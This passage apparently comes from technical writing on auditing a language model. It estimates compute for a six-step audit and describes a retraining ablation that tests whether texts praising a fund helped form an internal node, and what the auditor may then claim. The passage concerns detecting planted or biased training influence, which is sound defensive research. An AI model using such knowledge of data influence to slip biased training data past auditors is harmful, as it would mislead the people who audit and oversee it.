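The first four steps take little compute. The 384 GPU-hours used for heads in OLMo-2-7B are a rough guide to the compute needed for the fifth. The sixth requires training, which takes about six operations per weight per token, so one run with 7 billion weights and 20 billion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 580 hours for one run, or about 1,200 for both. If the release doesn't include the optimizer's running averages, both runs should start with the same new ones.

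The auditor doesn't need to record every update or compute metagradients through all of pretraining, since each would take at least another full training run. The auditor also doesn't need to trace the node's thousands of weights one by one. If the response first appears during reinforcement learning, the sixth step needs a different design, in which the auditor lets the model write new answers after the change and repeats both runs several times to average out chance.

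Without the sixth step, the auditor can say only that texts praising the fund were present when the node formed and that an influence estimate ranked them highly. If retraining without them weakens the node's response much more than the control does, the auditor can say that these texts, as a group, helped form the node in this run and from this checkpoint. The auditor would need further tests to show that a single document was responsible or to make a claim about any other model trained on the same data.
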